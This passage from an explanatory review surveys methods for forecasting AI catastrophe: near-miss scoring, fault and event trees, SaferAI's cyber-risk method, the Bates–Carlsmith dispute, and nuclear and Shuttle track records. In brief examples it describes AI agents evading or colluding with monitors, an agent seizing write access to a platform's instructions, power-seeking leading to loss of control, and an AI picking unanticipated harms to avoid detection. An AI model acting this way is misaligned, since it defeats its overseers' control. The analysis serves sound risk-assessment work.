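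OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older ChatGPT model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of cheating that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Overall, the method did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although it did better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

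Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. A behaviour at that rate would still occur about 30,000 times in a billion replies. All these methods also predict what a model will produce, and a bad output has to pass through several more steps before it harms society.

### Near misses

Nuclear regulators have little direct evidence on reactor meltdowns but plenty on smaller faults, such as failed pumps and stuck valves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission scores these faults by estimating the probability of core damage, given what had already gone wrong and which safeguards still worked. It calls a fault a precursor if this probability was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

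The same calculation could work for AI. Suppose an AI agent obtains a password that would let it shut down part of a power grid, but a monitoring system catches it. If the monitor misses one such case in 20, and the grid's operators would then fail to intervene in one case in ten, the probability of an accident once the agent had the password was 1/20 × 1/10, or one in 200.

Dividing the total score of all the near misses in a period by the length of the period gives an estimated accident rate. Suppose that over five years, regulators record eight events with a score of one in 10,000, one with a score of one in 1,000, and one with a score of one in 100. The scores add up to 0.0118 accidents over the five years, or about 0.0024 a year. By comparison, five years without an accident, taken alone, would be compatible with a yearly chance of an accident as high as 45%.

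The gain in precision comes entirely from the scores. In this example, a single event contributes 85% of the estimated rate, so an error in that event's score would change the estimate almost proportionally. Scoring an event requires knowing how the remaining safeguards fail. Engineers usually estimate this with an event tree, a diagram that follows a fault through the success or failure of each safeguard. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the first large-scale use of these trees to a 1975 study of American reactors. They consider the approach a poor fit for AI unless analysts adapt it substantially, because it assumes that people can list in advance most of the ways a system can fail. The safeguards around AI may also fail together. If the monitor in the power-grid example is a copy of the agent it watches, the one-in-20 figure could be far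 too low.

Trout and colleagues mention an AI agent that exploited a flaw in McKinsey's internal AI platform, which more than 40,000 people at the consulting firm use. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the database, including the instructions that govern the platform's AI. Scoring this as a near miss would be hard because an analyst would have to judge how likely an intruder with that access was to cause a disaster, and there are no failure statistics on which to base that judgment.

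Regulators would also have to hear about near misses. Mengesha and colleagues describe the current reporting laws as narrow. The European Union's rules leave out many harms that most people would consider serious, and California's apply only to a few developers and only to extreme events, such as a loss of control. Neither requires regulators to publish individual reports. Trout and colleagues suggest that the US government set up a database of voluntary, anonymous reports like the one NASA runs for aviation.

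### Whether small and large events share causes

Power laws, forecasts of the worst prompt, and near-miss scores all assume that large events arise in the same way as the smaller ones in the data. This is sometimes plausible. For example, a bug that deletes one company's files might also delete a thousand companies' files, and the two events might differ only in the number of victims.

Other large events could have causes that rarely produce small ones. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers the failure of an AI model that many companies rely on. They would all suffer losses at once, even if their everyday errors had been independent. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies the possibility that an AI system's behaviour changes suddenly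 once it crosses some threshold. Incidents from before the crossing might then be a poor guide to what follows.

A separate cause of this kind can be invisible in the record. In the invented case with a = 1, suppose that a second cause produces only disasters above $100 billion, at a rate of 0.005 a year. The true rate of such disasters would be 0.007 a year, 3.5 times the extrapolated 0.002, but the count of small incidents would be the same.

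Large events can also be rarer than we would expect from the small ones, because people react as they unfold. When the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, companies that hadn't yet caught it started switching off their computers. Henderson and colleagues give this as a reason to think their power law may be too pessimistic. Such reactions take time, so they are more likely to limit a disaster that spreads over days than one that is over in minutes.

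The median forecasts in the 2026 expert survey imply a rate of about 0.04 a year for disasters that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, about 16 million times as many people as the smaller threshold, they imply about 0.0004 a year if AI progress is slow and 0.002 if it is rapid. A single power law through these figures would need an exponent between 0.18 and 0.28, far below the 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues found for cyber losses. Extrapolating from the rate of 0.04 with an exponent of 0.74 would instead put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity at about one in five million a year.

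The two questions don't match exactly, because the first also counts disasters that are expensive but not deadly. Counting only the deadly ones would lower the exponent further. If the experts' answers are consistent, they must expect the worst catastrophes to happen in ways that smaller disasters don't, and counting smaller disasters can't show whether the experts are right.

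## Building the probability from a chain of steps

If the worst catastrophes happen in ways that smaller disasters don't, a forecaster can describe one of those ways and estimate how likely each step in it is. Nobody has good evidence about the chance that AI will black out a whole country. People do have evidence about how often intruders get into company networks, how often they escape notice, and how quickly engineers restore power after a failure. A *risk model* joins questions like these into an explicit chain or network leading from a hazard to a harm, with a probability on each step. (It is the analyst's model, not an AI model.)

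To combine the answers, the analyst multiplies them:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of getting into a power company's network, a 25% chance of staying hidden once inside, and a 10% chance of causing a blackout if they stay hidden. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of a blackout. The 25% and the 10% have to describe attackers who have already completed the earlier steps. Such attackers are probably more skilled than average, so figures for attackers in general would be too low.

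### Fault trees and event trees

A *fault tree* starts with the disaster and traces back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. Suppose the attackers could also get in through a software flaw, with a 10% chance of success. If the two ways in are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%, and the chance of a blackout rises to 0.7%.

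Engineers can also use the tree to find its minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the disaster. This tree has two, one for each way in, and both require the attackers to stay hidden. Better monitoring would therefore help against every attack in the tree, while fixing the software flaw would block only one way in.

An event tree, which the last section used for near misses, runs forwards from a single event. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company releasing, without enough safeguards, an AI model that can devise very convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that criminals adapt the model, a 20% chance that the defences then miss the attack, and a 5% chance that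 a missed attack compromises critical infrastructure. The worst outcome then has a probability of 0.5%. There is also a 9.5% chance of an attack that gets past the defences but does less damage, and a 40% chance of one that the defences stop. Analysts often use a fault tree to work out how likely each safeguard in an event tree is to fail.

Mapping the steps can be useful even without numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps pathways for six kinds of catastrophe, including a gradual loss of control, without assigning them probabilities.

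### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, made one of the first systematic attempts to put numbers on such pathways for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

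From 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method of attack, the analysts first chose nine realistic scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference. These ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

The second step splits each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

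The chance of success is itself calculated from a chain of steps, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use. An attack succeeds only if every tactic included in the scenario succeeds. Splitting the chain into narrower steps makes each question easier to understand but can make the answers worse. Experts who estimate a very narrow step may each picture a different attack, and their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

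Third, the analysts estimate all these factors for a world without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert reviewers. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person and only planted errors.

The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and go out of date with each new model.

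In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark results into factors of the risk model. A typical question asks how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI could solve. Nine cybersecurity experts answered such questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had up to 50 estimates to make, with a range for each. For the other eight scenarios, the analysts used answers from an AI model playing five different experts. (A later section discusses how far to trust either source.)

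Finally, a computer combines the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. It draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats the process many times with different experts and values.

The AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because the AI estimator predicted that current tools would hinder these attackers more than help them. They also noticed that the estimator's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's.

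The width of a range matters because of how the method converts it into an average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the formula is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely value is 10 and the range runs from 1 to 100, the mean is 23.5. If the range is 5 to 15, the mean is 10. Narrowing the range can therefore cut the estimated risk by more than half, even if nobody changes their best guess.

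Small disagreements between estimates also grow when analysts multiply the estimates together. For the scenario that both humans and the AI model assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70% too low makes the total about 11 times too low. Some of the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

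The method will probably be harder to apply to the catastrophes that worry people most. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident records, while no comparable database of biological attacks exists. It therefore predicts that experts will rely more on reasoning about biological attacks that have never happened. For a loss of control over AI, experts can't even use a world without AI as a baseline.

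### Networks and bands

A plain chain or tree does not easily represent a cause that affects several steps. In a *Bayesian network*, each uncertain quantity is a node, with arrows to the quantities that depend on it. An attacker's skill, for example, can have arrows to both breaking in and staying hidden. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Evidence about one node changes the probabilities of others through Bayes' theorem, so news of a successful break-in would raise the estimate of the attacker's skill.

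SaferAI uses a simple network of this kind to combine its estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using larger ones to decide when an AI system has become too dangerous. AI companies mostly set such thresholds according to what a model can do. Magic, which builds AI for coding, would count a model as critical if, among other things, it cut an expert attacker's cost of breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. This threshold doesn't account for how many attackers would use the model or how well defenders would respond, but the proposed networks could include both. The paper's case study of phishing considers how AI changes the quality, targeting and volume of messages, and how it helps to block them.

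These networks require many estimates. A yes-or-no node that depends on ten other yes-or-no nodes needs a table with 1,024 rows. In their account of a workshop on risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues note that ten factors have 45 pairs that might be related. Most current models avoid estimating these relationships by assuming that the factors are independent, which they say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders changing tactics in response to each other.

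Wisakanto and colleagues take a coarser approach, which Murray and colleagues summarise. Assessors place each likelihood in a broad band, with the bands spanning orders of magnitude, and combine it with a severity level. The suggested chain has only three steps: whether a dangerous capability exists, whether someone misuses it, and whether the misuse causes harm. Bands suit experts who can't distinguish 3% from 5%, but multiplying them produces a very wide range. If each step has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product ranges from one in a million to one in a thousand.

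### Three uncertain steps

A small example shows the effect of dependence. An attack has three steps, each with either a 10% or a 90% chance of success, and the forecaster thinks these two values are equally likely. The table lists the four possible situations. The second column gives their weights if learning the value for one step reveals nothing about the others. The third column gives their weights if a common cause, such as the AI system's general ability, makes all three steps easy or all three hard.

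| Steps with a 90% chance | Weight if unrelated | Weight if all alike | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| One | 37.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Two | 37.5% | 0% | 8.1% | 57% |
| Three | 12.5% | 50% | 72.9% | Almost 100% |

The average chance that one attempt succeeds is 12.5% if the steps are unrelated and 36.5% if they are all alike. The forecaster's opinion of each step is the same in both cases, so this threefold difference comes entirely from how the steps are related. The effect reverses at an OR gate, where either of two such steps would be enough. The chance of success is then 75% if the steps are unrelated and 59% if they are alike.

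The same problem can affect factors other than probabilities. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out any link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Suppose two cases are equally likely: 10 attackers with a 1% chance of success each, or 50 with a 5% chance each. The expected number of successes is 1.3, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives only 0.9.

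Analysts can keep ignorance separate from chance by running one simulation inside another. The outer loop draws a value for everything the analyst doesn't know, which here means whether each step has a 10% or a 90% chance. The inner loop holds those values fixed and simulates many possible years, randomly determining which attempts succeed. The computer records how many of those years contained a disaster, then returns to the outer loop and draws new values. Repeating this produces a probability-of-frequency curve like the one Kaplan and Garrick wanted.

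The last column of the table shows the result the inner loop would produce for ten attempts a year. Averaging over the outer loop gives a 37% chance of at least one success if the steps are unrelated, and about 50% if they are alike. An analyst who first reduced the unrelated steps to a single 12.5% and then treated the ten attempts as independent would get 74%, twice the right answer. As in the SketchyBot calculation, the mistake is to treat the attempts as independent when the unknown values stay the same from one attempt to the next.

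Murray and colleagues mention nested simulation but leave it out of their first version for simplicity. Their single loop draws values for the unknown factors and calculates the average damage for each draw. The spread of their results therefore shows how unsure the experts are about the damage in an average year, not how much worse than average a particular year could be. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

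### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that wouldn't seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use; (4) some of the systems in use do seek power, with very damaging results; (5) this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps to get about 5%, and later raised the estimate to about 10%.

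In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates (2022) argued that forecasts like this are too high because they ignore how unsure people are about each step. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund whose own central estimate was 15% if advanced AI is built. Bates adapted Carlsmith's chain to assume that advanced AI is built and put the six questions to 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying the six averages gave 18.7%.

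Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took a random respondent's answer to the first question, another random respondent's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the products were below 3%. Their geometric mean, the headline figure, was 1.6%.

The essay's explanation is that high and low answers don't cancel out in a chain. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step can't raise the total, even at 100%. This is true, and it explains why so many totals were small, but whether it justifies 1.6% depends on which average is used.

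The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For 10% and 90% this is 30%, so the geometric mean for the three-step example is 0.3³, or 2.7%. (Bates averaged the odds instead of the probabilities, which would give 3.2% if the steps are unrelated.) But a forecaster facing the four situations in the table should expect an attempt to succeed 12.5% of the time. Someone who charged $2.70 for a bet that pays $100 if the attack succeeds would lose $9.80 on average.

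Critics of the essay made the same objection, that forecasters have to average arithmetically over their own uncertainty, as for any predictive probability. In Bates's own results, about 5% of the simulated totals were 50% or higher. These alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, more than the 1.6% figure. The arithmetic mean of all the totals was 9.65%.

Multiplying the arithmetic means of the survey answers gives almost the same number without a simulation, 9.74%, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the steps are drawn independently. Missing answers account for the small difference. The 18.7% was higher because Bates had averaged the odds geometrically at each step, which gave answers close to 100% more influence. Changing the average used for the steps roughly halved the estimate, and changing the average used for the totals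 cut it by another factor of six.

Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether there would be ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none. In that case the average number is a poor guide to the probability of finding any. But the totals in Bates's simulation are already probabilities of catastrophe, so their average is what a forecaster needs.

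The essay describes the simulated totals as possible worlds we might be living in, and for a person unsure which world that is, the arithmetic mean is the right one. Some researchers recommend the geometric mean for pooling the odds that different people give to the same event (a later section examines this), and Bates's data came from different people. But most of the simulated totals mix answers from several respondents, so they aren't anybody's forecast.

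Mixing the answers also removes any tendency for worried respondents to give high figures for every step. Murray and colleagues avoid this by drawing all the factors in each simulation from the same expert. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If the answers are related in the same way as the steps in the third column of the table, even 9.65% could be too low.

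Bates cared more about the spread of the totals than about any average, and wanted funders to find out whether the risk is low or high before choosing a strategy. That advice can be sound even if 1.6% is wrong. But the survey asked for only one number per step. A respondent who answered 50% might have been sure the true chance was 50%, or might have thought it was either 1% or 99%. The spread therefore measures disagreement between respondents, and is weak evidence of how much any of them hoped to learn.

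### Whether long chains make the total too low

Carlsmith's critics complain more generally that a long enough chain can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%, so people who avoid probabilities close to 100% will lower the total with every step they add.

People may also estimate the chance of each step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. In the three-step example with a common cause, each step has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But success in the first step suggests that all the steps are easy, which raises the chance of the second to 82%. After two successes, the chance of the third is 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct answer, 36.5%.

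A defender can blame these faults on the answers rather than the chain. If a step follows almost automatically from the ones before it, its probability should be close to 100%, and including it should barely lower the overall probability. Bates tested this by merging some steps, leaving four. Very low overall probabilities became less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed.

Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and their average answer was 23.2%. That is about ten times the 2.3% obtained by multiplying each person's own six answers and then averaging the results in the same way. Bates instead compared the 23.2% with the 18.7%, which comes from averaging the group's answers to each question before multiplying, and took their closeness as a sign that people's views were consistent. Bates would blame the tenfold gap on the direct answers, since people are bad at multiplying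 probabilities in their heads, while a critic would blame it on the six answers, for the reasons above, and the survey data can't settle which explanation is right.

Even if every probability in a chain is correct, the chain covers only one route to catastrophe. Three independent routes with a 12.5% chance each would together give a 33% chance of catastrophe. Defenders of Carlsmith's approach can fairly ask critics to specify the other routes and estimate their probabilities. Bates searched for models of AI catastrophe with a probability on every step and found Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews that put different numbers into it.

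## When the risk model itself is wrong

A risk model's probabilities hold only if the model is right. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has given the chance on the assumption that its argument is sound. The overall chance also depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed, and on how likely the catastrophe would be in that case:

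P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it does. The chance of both is one in a million, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument was flawed.

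This correction changes extremely small estimates the most. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if only one such argument in a million were flawed, and a disaster occurred in only one in a million of the flawed cases, the overall chance would be one in a trillion, which is 10²⁸ times as high as 10⁻⁴⁰.

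### Estimating the two new terms

Ord and colleagues use error rates in other work to estimate the chance of a flaw in a risk analysis. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose roughly 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives may depend on it. Risk analysts probably do better, but Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess.

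Small error rates add up over a long argument. In one safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York, the conclusion that the risk of disaster was below two in a billion per year rested on about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

Ord and colleagues look for errors in the theory, the model built from it, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because his theory of heat did not include radioactive decay, which was still unknown. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out lithium-7's contribution, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software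 used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. These examples show that all three kinds of error happen, but not how often.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. A forecaster could start with the probability they would have given without the argument, perhaps based on a reference class. But a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and some mistakes change the answer by only a few percent. A forecaster who counts every small mistake as a flaw should therefore use a lower chance of catastrophe for flawed arguments than one who counts only fatal errors.

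The correction moves a forecast towards the risk that would remain if the argument failed, so it can lower a high figure as well as raise a low one. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. Suppose each figure came from a single argument with a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk if it was flawed was 10%. The sceptics' figure would rise to about 0.6%, five times as high, and the worried group's would fall to 19.5%. But the participants gave their overall opinions, which should already allow for the chance of being wrong, so correcting them would count the same doubt twice. The formula is meant for figures calculated from an argument, such as the output of a risk model.

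A second argument helps if it can still hold when the first fails. In the original example, two independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, would both fail one time in a million. The contribution of flaws to the risk would drop from one in a million to one in a billion. But if both arguments relied on a theory with a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the contribution would be about one in ten million, however good the rest of each argument was.

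The accelerator analysis also shows that it can be hard to agree on what counts as a flaw. Ord and colleagues say that after the machine had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a serious flaw in the safety case, which had ignored the survivor problem. If Thomas's later criticism of that kind of reasoning is right, the mistake may have been in Tegmark and Bostrom's correction instead.

Some critics object that the argument would make any action look dangerous, since nobody can completely rule out that even dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They add that even if their own argument had a 90% chance of being wrong, a reader should still raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

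### What happened to the reactors

Nuclear power has a long enough record to test a risk model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used fault trees and event trees to estimate that the core of an American reactor would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By then, reactors of the type it covered had run commercially for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melted core. That record alone was consistent with a yearly chance as high as 1.5% per reactor, so most of the confidence in the lower figure came from the model.

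Core melts have since been more frequent than that. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts in the world's power reactors by the end of 2011: one in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. They left out military and experimental reactors, and treated the three melted cores at Fukushima as one accident because the same tsunami caused them all.

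Other ways of counting accidents give different rates. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes experimental reactors and counts ten accidents that damaged a core. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the industry's World Nuclear Association, lists only three "significant accidents". The last column of the table shows how many core melts the 1975 estimate would predict over the same number of reactor-years.

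| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Predicted core melts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts in US power reactors, to 2011 | 1 | 3,731 | 1 in 3,700 | 0.19 |
| Core melts in power reactors worldwide, to 2011 | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 0.74 |
| The same, counting Fukushima as three | 6 | 14,766 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.74 |
| Core damage, including experimental reactors, to 2021 | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.95 |
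| "Significant accidents" at power plants | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1.0 |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors. If its estimate was right, there was a 17% chance of at least one core melt among them by the end of 2011, so Three Mile Island doesn't refute it. The same estimate gives only a 0.7% chance of four or more melts worldwide, so it was almost certainly too low for the world's reactors as a whole. But these included designs the study hadn't analysed, such as Chernobyl's.

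The study also estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. If that range applied to core melts, the estimate could be as high as one in 4,000, close to the observed rate. A history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the study's executive summary presented its low probabilities with an assurance that "belied its underlying uncertainty". After strong criticism, the commission set up an outside review in 1977. According to *Reports Summary Wash 1400*, fault trees and event trees were still considered the best tool available, provided analysts had adequate data.

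Later models seem to have done worse on more severe accidents. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) took one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years as a pessimistic reading of typical estimates. That rate predicts about one melt over the history of nuclear power, but they counted three to five. It also predicts 0.1 large releases of radioactivity, but there had been two to four. They warn that such small numbers can't support broad conclusions. They also found that older risk curves underestimated the frequency of accidents costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100, although the accident data they used included many kinds of nuclear facility besides power reactors.

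Sornette and colleagues suspect that the models missed ways one failure leads to another. Analysts usually assumed a good safety culture, included only unintentional failures, and modelled each reactor separately. At Fukushima, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors on the same site. Leaving out deliberate acts would be more serious for AI, since many of the feared catastrophes begin with an attacker.

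For the worst reactor accidents, the record is too short to show which estimate was better. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, US officials in 1957 estimated from a poll of experts that the chance of an accident that could kill 3,400 people was around one in a million per reactor-year. The 1975 study gave about one in a billion for an accident that killed 3,300. No such accident has happened in twenty thousand reactor-years, as we would expect at either rate.

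*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that studies have almost universally found that nuclear risk models greatly underestimate accidents. This is strong evidence about nuclear power but weaker evidence about risk models in general, because researchers have more reason to check a model after an accident. If a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million when it is really one in a billion, probably nobody will ever discover the mistake.

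### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. By the time the programme ended in 2011, two of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, had resulted in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate.

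This comparison slightly favors the engineers because Feynman collected their figures after *Challenger* had been lost. A fairer test uses only the 110 later flights, which included the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was 67% at the engineers' rate and 0.11% at the managers'. The managers' figure still looks far too low. The engineers' figure fits well, but the result wouldn't have been very surprising at a rate of 1 in 30 or 1 in 1,000 either.

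The Shuttle record is evidence that people responsible for keeping a programme running can be far too optimistic about its safety. AI companies that assess their own models have a similar conflict of interest. The record provides little evidence about fault trees, since neither group's figure came from a careful one.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before *Challenger*'s last launch. It argues that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, so the two cases differ only in degree in their lack of objective probabilities. The difference is still considerable, because the engineers could examine hardware from 24 earlier shuttle flights.

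### Scenarios nobody listed

A risk model can also be wrong because its makers never thought of the way the disaster would happen. The *Reactor Safety Study* conceded that nobody could prove its list of accidents was complete, but considered it unlikely that a missing one would change the total risk much. It had some grounds for this, because a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, and physicists knew what could cause that.

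AI catastrophes have no known bottleneck of this kind. Even for cyberattacks, SaferAI modelled only nine scenarios from its 560 possible combinations. Jackson and colleagues report concerns that current AI risk models may therefore produce only lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can help a government decide which safeguard to buy first, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound. Nobody has an objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough.

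*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to lengthen the list. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened, including who does what, in what order, and where a different choice would have prevented it. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it in the New York subway. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely the events in the story are and how much damage they would do. The agency adds these estimates to those for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result, and writes another story.

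The paper uses a mathematical model to compare this process with that of an analyst who thinks of each scenario only by luck. Suppose a scenario happens once every 1,000 years on average and would cause $100 billion in damage, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the analyst has a 20% chance of thinking of it, their estimate will be $80 million a year too low on average.

This result depends on the model's assumption that underwriters' errors in estimating damage cancel out. If underwriters gave each of a hundred far-fetched stories a one in 10,000 chance when the true chance was one in a million, they would put the total chance at about 1% instead of 0.01%.

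That danger is the main reason for keeping narrators and underwriters apart. Narrators who have just written a frightening story may find it too believable, and independent underwriters can give it a low probability. The model assumes this independence. In the model, the process improves the forecast only if the underwriters are sceptical enough to offset the narrators' exaggeration. If the underwriters are just as anxious as the narrators, the process can make the forecast worse. The damage is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other stories to dilute an exaggerated one.

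The model doesn't estimate how much risk remains in scenarios that nobody has discovered. It treats that risk as a fixed remainder that neither the agency nor the lucky analyst can see, so it drops out of the comparison. The agency should write another story if the expected benefit justifies the effort, but it is hard to know when to stop because the benefit depends on a scenario that nobody has yet imagined. A long list of scenarios may also make the people who wrote it overconfident about what is missing.

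The remainder may also change. *Dark Speculation* points out that an AI system trying to avoid detection might choose a kind of harm that people haven't written about. Keeping some stories secret could help, but it would make it harder for researchers to share what they learn.

The paper reports no trial of the full method on AI. Its closest real example is a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, but it asked mainly for losses, not the probability of the attack.

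## Getting probabilities from experts, forecasters and AI models

Most of the numbers in an AI risk model come from *elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people or AI systems. Analysts use it because they can't look up the chance that criminals will adapt an AI model or that an AI system will escape human control. They can ask for the probability of one step in the chain of events leading to a catastrophe, or of the catastrophe itself.

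### What the surveys asked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or other dangers. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, the tournament had four stages, in which participants revised their forecasts and argued over them in teams, with prizes for explaining their reasoning well in writing. For questions about the years after 2030, participants also earned points for predicting one another's answers, as a substitute for waiting for the outcomes (a later section covers this method).

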